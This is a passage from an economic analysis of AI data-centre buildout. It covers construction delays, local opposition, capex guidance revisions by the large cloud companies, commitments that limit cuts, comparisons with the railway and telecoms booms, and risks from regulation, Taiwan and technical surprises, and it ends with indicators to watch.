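| Meta Prometheus | May 2026 | January to July 2027 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | July 2026 | about November 2026 |

Every site was late, but the three that reached their targets were only two to four months behind schedule. Some of the apparent delay may come from revised power estimates rather than slow construction.

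Forecasts for 2027 and 2028 have slipped further. Hyperion's first phase has moved from January 2028 to the end of that year. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now gives May 2028 as the forecast date for the full site, eight months later than the forecast made in November 2025. The date changed after Microsoft redesigned the site to have more buildings.

Hyperion's delay also affects the world total. Together with a lower estimate for the chips at Cedar Rapids, it removes about 4.5 million, or roughly a quarter, of the 17 million H100-equivalents that were due between January 2027 and April 2028 in Epoch AI's June list. These figures exclude sites that Epoch AI has added since.

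Broader surveys also find frequent delays. Historically, about 72% of data centres due within a year have opened on time, according to Goldman Sachs. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported an estimate by the research firm Sightline Climate that up to half of projects due in 2026 could be late. Up to 11 GW of their planned capacity showed no sign of construction in February, although building usually takes 12 to 18 months.

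In the spring, the satellite-data company SynMax found signs of delay at about 40% of AI data center sites. The companies denied falling behind, according to Tom's Hardware (*Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*).

Delays of this kind set capacity back by months rather than years. If 40% of new capacity opened six months late, the average gigawatt would arrive about two and a half months late. A delay of the same length every year would not lower the growth rate, so the risk to the trend is that delays lengthen. If a site is late, its chips can also go to another site that is ready.

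Cancellation is a greater problem for projects that haven't started construction. In *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), Uptime Institute expects developers to build half of all proposed sites above 100 megawatts, and only half of those to reach their planned power. On that basis, only about a quarter of the power in announced plans will ever be used.

### Local opposition

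Residents object to data centres because of higher electricity bills, water use, noise and air pollution, and local governments can reject a site or ban new ones. Lordstown, Ohio, which hosts a small Stargate site, has banned future data centres, and residents have opposed the Stargate site in Saline Township, Michigan. After the November 2026 elections, *A 'mismatch in timing'* (Arshad, 2026) reported that voters had made it harder for data centres to get power and that technology companies were turning to their own gas plants.

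A moratorium, or temporary ban, usually stops new applications and leaves projects under construction alone. Construction takes 18 to 24 months after permits are issued, so most sites that will open by the end of 2028 need their permits by mid-2027. Bans that towns adopt after that will mainly affect sites opening in 2029 or later. Opposition can still delay earlier sites if it holds up the gas plant or power line that a finished building needs. Developers can move to places with less opposition, and many will choose Texas, but they then have to join another queue for a grid connection.

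### Does each tenfold increase take a year longer?

Epoch AI argued in 2025 that lead times would slow the growth of AI compute even if money remained available. Its estimates rise with the size of the investment:

| A developer's investment in compute | Main constraint | Lead time, years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under $30 million | renting chips | about 0 |
| $30 million to $1 billion | buying chips | 0.5 |
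| $3 billion | building a data centre | 1–2 |
| $10–30 billion | a very large data centre and its power plant | 2–3 |
| $300 billion | a new chip factory | 4–5 |

Each tenfold increase therefore adds about a year. Another assumption is that investors will not pay for a thousandfold increase at once, because the returns are uncertain. They fund one step, wait for the resulting products to earn money, and decide on the next. Longer lead times lengthen each wait, and the delays accumulate.

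OpenAI had over $15 billion of compute at the time, and this was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI expected lengthening lead times to delay this until around 2035. Epoch AI was uncertain about the size of this effect, and thought lead times might grow by as little as four months with each tenfold increase in scale.

The data centers companies had built by 2026 support the claim about construction. xAI put its first 100,000 chips into Colossus 1 in 122 days. Colossus 2 took nearly 16 months to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents, almost a year longer for about eleven times the computing power. This compares only two sites, but Hyperion also fits the claim. The 2025 article gave it a lead time of four to five years, which now looks more accurate than the more optimistic dates Epoch AI gave later.

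However, developers can start earning from a large site's first halls long before the last ones open, which shortens the wait that the argument depends on. Colossus 2 had 278,000 H100-equivalents within eight months, and Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* estimates that Amazon had 300,000 running there after 16 months, while building continued.

The assumption about investors has been less accurate. OpenAI expected to spend about three times as much on compute in 2026 as in 2025, well above the 2.2-fold growth that Epoch AI started from. Anthropic signed contracts for 14.8 GW in 11 months without waiting for results from each site. Revenue from existing models grew rapidly, which gave investors evidence earlier than the argument assumed, and developers started many sites at the same time.

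A trillion-dollar cluster could arrive well before 2035, if "cluster" means all the compute one developer uses, as in Epoch AI's calculation. OpenAI's plan for 30 GW by 2030 would cost about $1.1 trillion at $38 billion per gigawatt. In April 2026, OpenAI had no likely supplier or site for about 8 GW of that, and many of the other sites will probably open late, so 2031 or 2032 seems more realistic than 2030. A date near 2035 would become likely again if lenders insisted on returns from one round of building before funding the next.

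## How spending plans have been revised and what would change them again

Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each raised their 2026 capex plans by 10% to 12% during the year. Microsoft lowered its figure twice, first because it changed its accounting and then because suppliers delivered late. Neither reduction was due to weak demand, so evidence about deeper cuts has to come from earlier years and investment booms.

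### Guidance for 2026 through the year

The figures are in billions of dollars. Dashes mark quarters without a known figure.

| Company | January–February | April | July | October |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 180–190 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Amazon | about 200 | – | – | about 220 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 125–145 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | – | about 190 | about 175 | about 170 |

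Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft all announced higher spending on the same evening in April (Gerut, 2026, *Microsoft, Meta, and Google just announced billions more in AI spending*). Alphabet made its largest increase, $15 billion, in July. Meta raised the top of its spending range only once but raised the bottom three times, so its later revisions mostly ruled out lower spending.

Counting Microsoft's April figure as its starting point, the combined midpoints rose from $695 billion to $730 billion in October. Microsoft's accounting change removed about $15 billion from the total without changing what the company builds. Without that change, the total would have risen by about $50 billion, or 7%. Planned computing capacity rose by less, because Meta, like Microsoft, attributed part of its April figure to higher component prices.

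Companies' first guidance for a year tends to be too low. In 2025, Alphabet first planned to spend about $75 billion and ended up spending $91.4 billion. The four companies should give their first full figures for 2027 in January and February. If they raise those figures by about 11% during the year, as three of them did in 2026, an initial total of $1.05 trillion would be enough to reach the $1.17 trillion that TrendForce's growth rate implies.

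### Why Microsoft's figure fell

Microsoft (2026) forecast $190 billion in April, then lowered the forecast in July because of the change in lease accounting described earlier. It cut the forecast again in October, to $170 billion, because some contracts for processor capacity from outside suppliers slipped into the first half of 2027 (金融界, *部分GPU算力合同延期，微软下调2026年资本开支预期至1700亿美元*, 2026). Microsoft's quarterly figures support this explanation, because the shortfall of about $5 billion in the September quarter accounts for the whole October cut. The company had spent $118.1 billion by the end of September, which leaves about $52 billion for the last quarter. That matches the forecast of more than $50 billion from Amy Hood, its finance chief, which she would probably have lowered if demand had weakened.

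Hood also said that demand still exceeded supply, as Herrera reported, and that Microsoft would seek more financing when it saw fit (金融界's *微软CFO：预计2027财年下半年资本支出将加速增长 全年资本支出约为1700亿美元* (2026)). A company planning to cut investment would need less new funding.

Microsoft may have caused part of the delay. CNBC reported that Microsoft had asked for better networking equipment at sites run by IREN, a specialist cloud firm, and that this pushed some start dates to January or February 2027. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026) adds that IREN postponed its target of more than $4 billion in annual revenue by one or two months. IREN blamed its suppliers' schedules and a design change by a customer it did not name.

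In November, Bloomberg and CNBC reported that Microsoft was reviewing its contracts with several specialist cloud firms, including CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda. Microsoft had not decided which to drop, and its spokesperson did not confirm the review. Bloomberg also reported that Microsoft was winding down its use of Oracle's AI cloud after the two companies did not renew a contract. If Microsoft replaces rented capacity with its own, its computing power need not fall. But the specialist firms would lose a customer whose contracts help them borrow, and Nvidia expects these firms to provide much of its growth.

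Shareholders' reactions to higher spending became less favourable during the year. In April, Alphabet's shares rose almost 7% after hours when it raised its guidance, although Meta's fell more than 6%. In July, Alphabet raised its guidance again and its shares fell (SiliconANGLE, *Alphabet's stock sinks after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again*, 2026). A week later, Microsoft did not raise its plan, and its shares gained as much as 10% after hours. *微软未上调2026年资本开支指引，盘后拉涨* (李, 2026) linked the gain to relief about spending. Good results explain part of the gain, since the shares had already risen nearly 5% before Microsoft gave its capex figure.

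### Earlier cuts and what followed

Meta is the clearest recent example of a large technology company cutting capex under shareholder pressure. In October 2022 it forecast capex of $34–39 billion for 2023. Its shares fell by about a quarter the next day, because its advertising revenue was shrinking while its spending grew. Meta lowered the forecast to $30–33 billion in February 2023 and $27–30 billion in July, and it spent about $28 billion. That was 23% below the midpoint of its first forecast and 12% less than in 2022.

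Meta first cut its planned spending about three months after its share price fell, and its actual spending fell within the year. Much of the saving came from a new data-centre design that was cheaper and quicker to build, fewer ordinary servers, and projects that slipped into 2024. Meta spent about $39 billion in 2024, 40% more than in 2023. It could change its spending quickly partly because it had far fewer long-term contracts than the cloud companies have now.

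Microsoft's change in early 2025 had much less effect on its total spending. In February, analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had cancelled leases for a couple of hundred megawatts of data centres. In March, they said it had abandoned projects totalling about 2 GW in the United States and Europe over six months. Google and Meta took over some of the capacity, though many investors had taken Microsoft's withdrawal as a sign of oversupply. Microsoft's quarterly capex rose from $21.4 billion in early 2025 to $45.2 billion in the quarter to September 2026. By then it had been telling investors for more than a year that it was short of capacity.

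OpenAI has also changed its stated long-term total. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026 CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030. Part of the difference comes from the shorter period. Spread evenly, the $1.4 trillion would have meant about $875 billion in the five years to the end of 2030, so the new total is about 30% lower. The earlier plan probably put more of the spending in later years, which would make the actual cut smaller.

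OpenAI did not sign fewer contracts as a result. Its announced deals came to about $750 billion by September 2026, and in April it was still planning for 30 GW by 2030. The $600 billion figure therefore seems to reflect a more realistic view of when OpenAI would pay, or of what it could show investors, and to be only weak evidence that it wanted less computing power.

The letter of intent between OpenAI and Nvidia had a similar history. In September 2025 the companies announced that OpenAI would deploy at least 10 GW of Nvidia systems and that Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion as each gigawatt went into service. They never signed a final contract for the investment. In February 2026 Nvidia instead agreed to invest $30 billion as part of a wider funding round. The equipment plan is still in place, since Nvidia now counts about 12 GW of existing and planned commitments from OpenAI.

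In the last three cases, a company dropped a lease, spending total or financing plan while the industry's spending continued to rise. Other buyers wanted the capacity, and investors were willing to provide money in other forms. Neither condition would hold if demand fell across the industry, so these cases give little indication of how large a general cut would be. Meta's experience is a better guide to how quickly companies would cut, because its own revenue was falling.

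### How much companies can still cut

Plans become harder to cut as the planned spending date approaches. Buildings take 18 to 24 months once a developer has permits, and chips take about six months to arrive. Those lead times give a rough idea of what companies have settled by December 2026.

| Period | Buildings | Chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January–June 2027 | nearly all under construction or finished | mostly on order |
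| July–December 2027 | mostly under construction | many orders can still change |
| January–June 2028 | many under construction | most orders still to come |
| July–December 2028 | some not yet started | almost all orders still to come |

Suppose that the five largest cloud companies plan to spend $1.3 trillion in 2027, 55% of it in the second half, and that two thirds of the spending is on servers and other short-lived equipment. If they stopped ordering this equipment in January, they could cut up to $480 billion from the second half, or 37% of the year's plan. In 2028, they could avoid all spending on short-lived equipment, about $870 billion if total spending would otherwise have stayed at $1.3 trillion, along with the cost of any buildings they had not started. These are upper limits, because contracts would require the companies to pay for some of the equipment anyway.

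Hood similarly said in July that Microsoft's land and building projects are quite flexible, because the company can change their timing or install processors in stages. She added that it could use spare capacity for its own software. But only a building's owner has that flexibility, because a company that has signed a long lease must pay rent once the building is ready, whether or not it installs any chips.

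At the end of June 2026, Microsoft had $329.1 billion of leases, mostly for data centres, that had not yet started and will do so at various dates up to June 2033, according to techstock01, in *Microsoft*. Its contracts with customers are much shorter, averaging 2.3 years, so it is relying on customers to renew. Fewer of its leases will now count as capex, so its capex guidance might barely change if it decided to rent fewer buildings in 2028. Its total of leases not yet started would be a better indicator of such a decision.

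Alphabet gives the most detail about its commitments. Rijo reported that at the end of September the company had $924.4 billion of purchase commitments and $130.5 billion of data-centre and energy leases that had not yet started. These total about $1.05 trillion, so the $1.08 trillion mentioned earlier must include some other obligations. Alphabet has also given $98.5 billion of guarantees for other companies' data centres and power equipment, on which it will pay only if those companies or their tenants fail to.

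Alphabet's June figures show more clearly when its commitments fall due. Its purchase commitments stood at $811 billion, nearly $500 billion more than three months earlier, with $200.7 billion of the total due within a year, according to 金融界's *Alphabet(GOOGL.US)AI军备竞赛“押注”加速！未履行采购承诺飙升至8110亿美元 算力扩张进入新阶段* (2026). Alphabet would spend $240 billion to $270 billion on capex over the same 12 months if it met its 2026 guidance and then kept to the pace of late 2026. The $200.7 billion equals 74% to 84% of that capex, but the share of capex already committed is lower because the commitments also include electricity, inventory and content licences.

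The other $610 billion was due after June 2027. Spread evenly to the end of 2031, that would be about $136 billion a year, or 45% of the $300 billion that analysts expect Alphabet to spend in 2027. Some payments fall after 2031, which lowers the share. But Alphabet is signing new contracts quickly. Its purchase commitments grew by another $113 billion between June and September, if the two totals are comparable. By the end of 2027 it may have committed to most of its 2028 spending, but in December 2026 it can probably still change half or more of it.

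These commitments have grown faster than Alphabet's contracted sales. At the end of March, Google Cloud had a backlog of $462 billion, and Alphabet had a little over $311 billion of purchase commitments. Six months later, Alphabet's purchase commitments were 63% larger than its total revenue backlog of $567.7 billion. Alphabet does not have to match every purchase with a cloud contract, because it needs much of the equipment for search, advertising and its own AI models, but it now depends more on sales it has yet to make.

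Companies rarely publish cancellation terms for chips and buildings. Anthropic's filing is an exception, and it shows that the company's commitments are much firmer up to September 2027 than afterward. Buyers can also ask suppliers to postpone a delivery or substitute a different product, and suppliers often agree because they want the customer's next order.

Spending also tends to continue because a half-finished site may be worth completing even if it no longer justifies its full cost. Buildings and power equipment account for about $14 billion of the $38 billion cost of a typical one-gigawatt site. Once a company has paid for them, it only has to decide whether another $24 billion for servers and networking will earn enough. A sudden stop in 2027 is therefore unlikely unless revenue falls sharply or lenders withdraw.

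### Earlier investment booms

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told analysts in July that "all of us are reading this 1873", referring to the financial crisis that ended a boom in American railway building. He expects ups and downs in AI too, and said a company has to "run an efficient railroad" to get through them.

| Boom | Yearly investment at its height | Main sources of money | What followed |
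| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| British railways, 1840s | about 7% of British GDP in 1847 | shares paid for in instalments | construction peaked two years after share prices |
| US railways, to 1873 | over 7,000 miles of new track in 1871 | bonds, many sold in Europe | under 2,000 miles in 1875 |
| US telecoms, late 1990s | a little over 1% of US GDP in 2000 | bonds, bank loans and supplier loans | investment fell by more than half by 2003 |
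| AI data centres, 2026 | about 1.5% to 2% of US GDP | mostly companies' own cash, with growing debt | – |

The AI figure assumes that the five cloud companies spend about $0.8 trillion in 2026, 60% to 80% of it on AI, and that US output is about $32 trillion. It overstates domestic investment by including what the companies build abroad, but it leaves out other firms' data centres. Relative to the economy, AI investment is already larger by this measure than investment in the telecoms boom was, but well below that in the British railway boom. If the five companies spend $1.3 trillion in 2027, AI's share of that would be roughly 2.3% to 3.1% of US output.

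Telecoms companies relied much more on debt. Many new network operators borrowed to lay cable before they had customers. When lenders withdrew in 2000 and 2001, those operators had no other business to pay for construction or interest. Most AI spending still comes from companies with large profits from advertising, software or retail. Specialist cloud firms, single-site developers and Oracle more closely resemble the telecoms companies.

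Nvidia's support for its customers is also similar in scale to Lucent's, relative to revenue. Lucent, then the largest American maker of telephone equipment, had promised customers about $8 billion of loans and other financing in 2000, equal to 24% of its yearly revenue. Nvidia's $118 billion of guarantees equals 28% of its expected revenue for fiscal 2027. Lucent lent money directly, whereas Nvidia pays only if a customer or project defaults, and Nvidia is far more profitable. But in both cases the supplier would take losses on its support as its sales fell.

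The telecoms industry also misjudged demand. Executives repeated a claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, but the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko found that it was doubling roughly every year. Operators laid so much fibre that only a few per cent of it was in use after the crash, and prices for network capacity collapsed. AI companies have better evidence of demand, since cloud companies are selling nearly all their working capacity and rents for old chips have risen. But this is only evidence of present demand, and the telecoms industry was also short of capacity on some routes before its new networks opened.

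Spending can keep rising after investors lose confidence, as it did on British railways in the 1840s. Investors paid a small deposit for their shares and owed the rest as construction advanced. Share prices peaked in 1845, but companies kept collecting the instalments and building, so investment did not peak until 1847. Signed leases and purchase commitments could similarly keep AI spending growing. If shares in AI companies fell sharply in early 2027, capex might keep growing for most of the year before falling in 2028.

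If AI spending fell as telecoms spending did, the amount of compute added each year could still grow, but more slowly. Suppose that the five companies' spending halved from $1.3 trillion in 2027 to $650 billion in 2030, other buyers' spending also halved, and compute per dollar grew 1.45-fold a year. The world would then add about 117 million H100-equivalents in 2030, up from 77 million in 2027, an average increase of only about 15% a year. At that rate, developers could no longer expect each generation of models to use many times more compute than the last.

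### Laws, export controls and Taiwan

Bills in the US Congress would license, slow or ban advanced AI development, though none had become law by early December 2026. Their effect on spending would depend on what they restrict. If companies needed approval before releasing a model, its revenue would be delayed, but they would still need chips to train it and to serve older models to customers. A limit on training would affect spending more directly, because OpenAI and Anthropic use about half or more of their compute for research and training.

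Even a law passed in 2027 would have little direct effect on the capacity that opens in 2028, because a regulator could not apply it without detailed rules, which often take a year or more to write. Lenders and managers could react sooner, because they would hesitate to pay for a site that might be only partly useful when it opened in 2029. Sites designed for very large training runs would be most at risk, since owners can use smaller sites near cities for many kinds of work.

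Export controls change who can buy chips more than how many chips the world produces, at least during a shortage. Worldwide spending on AI chips grew 1.63-fold after inflation in 2025, even though the US banned sales of Nvidia's H20 to China that year. Nvidia's 75% growth outlook already excludes sales of data-centre processors to China, so tighter rules on that market would not lower it. Controls on the Gulf states could delay projects such as Stargate UAE within months.

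If chips became plentiful, Nvidia could no longer sell restricted chips to other buyers at the same price, so an export ban would reduce its revenue and its orders from suppliers. Looser export controls would increase both. They would add little to world supply in 2027 but could give chipmakers and memory makers more confidence to expand for 2029.

A war or blockade around Taiwan would reduce AI investment faster than any law. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD all depend on TSMC for their best processors, and TSMC makes most of its advanced chips on the island. Chips already in transit or in stock might last one or two quarters. After that, deliveries would fall sharply, and cloud companies could not spend the money they had set aside for servers. Replacing the lost factories would take at least two to three years, even with unlimited funding. TSMC's Arizona plants would help, but they produce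 much less and have relied on Taiwan for some packaging.

Existing chips would become far more valuable in that case, and developers with their own data centres would gain an advantage over those waiting for new ones. We can't estimate how likely a conflict is from spending plans, so all the earlier cases for 2028 hold only if TSMC can keep producing.

### Surprises in the technology

If larger models stopped being much better than smaller ones, developers would have less reason to pay for large training runs. They would find this out only after training and testing a model, when they had already signed contracts for the next round of capacity. Since Anthropic arranges compute 12 to 18 months in advance, a disappointing model in early 2027 would mainly change spending from mid-2028 onwards. Developers could also use spare chips to serve customers or do other kinds of research, so spending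 would fall by much less than training's share of compute.

The cloud companies' capex grew about 1.7-fold in 2025 despite two scares. In late 2024, several news organisations reported that new models at leading developers were improving less than expected. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that it said had cost little to train, and Nvidia's shares fell 17% in one day because investors thought AI might need fewer chips. Developers, however, found other uses for compute, such as letting models reason for longer before they answer. This gives reason to expect spending to survive one disappointing model, but managers would find it harder to dismiss several in a row together with weak revenue.

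Technical progress can also raise spending. In April, Microsoft's Nadella said that the company's AI agent for Excel hardly worked until a better model arrived, and argued that a company needs capacity ready when that happens. Managers who believe this will build somewhat ahead of demand, so one weak quarter will affect their plans less.

Spending can respond to better products within months, as it did with coding agents. After the agents improved around the end of 2025, revenue at Anthropic and OpenAI surged. Alphabet and Meta raised their spending guidance in April, and Alphabet's purchase commitments rose by nearly $500 billion between March and June. The better agents therefore took about four months to affect budgets and about six to affect long-term contracts. Higher component prices and Anthropic's own large orders also contributed to the increase.

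AI that speeds up AI research could have a stronger effect. If agents can design and run experiments, a developer is limited less by how many skilled researchers it has and more by how many chips it has. Extra compute then becomes more valuable even before it brings in revenue from customers. A developer that feared falling behind might outbid cloud customers for existing capacity within months.

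World supply could not respond that fast, because new chip factories take years to build. At first, chip prices would rise and the leading developers would get a larger share of compute, but there would be little extra computing power before 2029. Better algorithms could also reduce the compute each experiment needs, though so far developers have run more experiments. If the share of developers' compute going to research rose while chip rents were also rising, that would be evidence that this has begun to change budgets. Higher rents alone would not be enough, because growing revenue could explain them.

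### What to watch

Several thresholds in the table come from calculations earlier in this section or in the sections on revenue and cloud spending. The Nvidia figure assumes that by July 2027 the company should have ordered about 43% of what it needs for fiscal 2029, the share it had ordered for fiscal 2028 a year earlier.

| Indicator | Threshold | Plan it would change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First 2027 capex guidance from Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta | under $0.9 trillion | 2027 spending, down to roughly the pace of late 2026 |
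| The same guidance | over $1.05 trillion | 2027 spending, up to TrendForce's forecast or higher |
| Alphabet's purchase commitments | two quarterly falls in a row | Alphabet's capex in 2028 |
| Nvidia's supply commitments for fiscal 2029 | under $110 billion in July 2027 | chip output in 2028, to below the middle case |
| Rent for an H100 | under $2 an hour for a full quarter | chip orders for the following year, first at specialist cloud firms |
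| Combined annualised revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI | growth below 1.5-fold a year | new developer contracts for 2028 and later |
| Oracle's credit rating | below investment grade | data centres Oracle is building for OpenAI |
| US legislation | a law that limits large training runs | training sites due to open from 2029 |
| Research share of leading developers' compute | over two thirds, while chip rents rise | developers' plans for 2028 and 2029, upwards |
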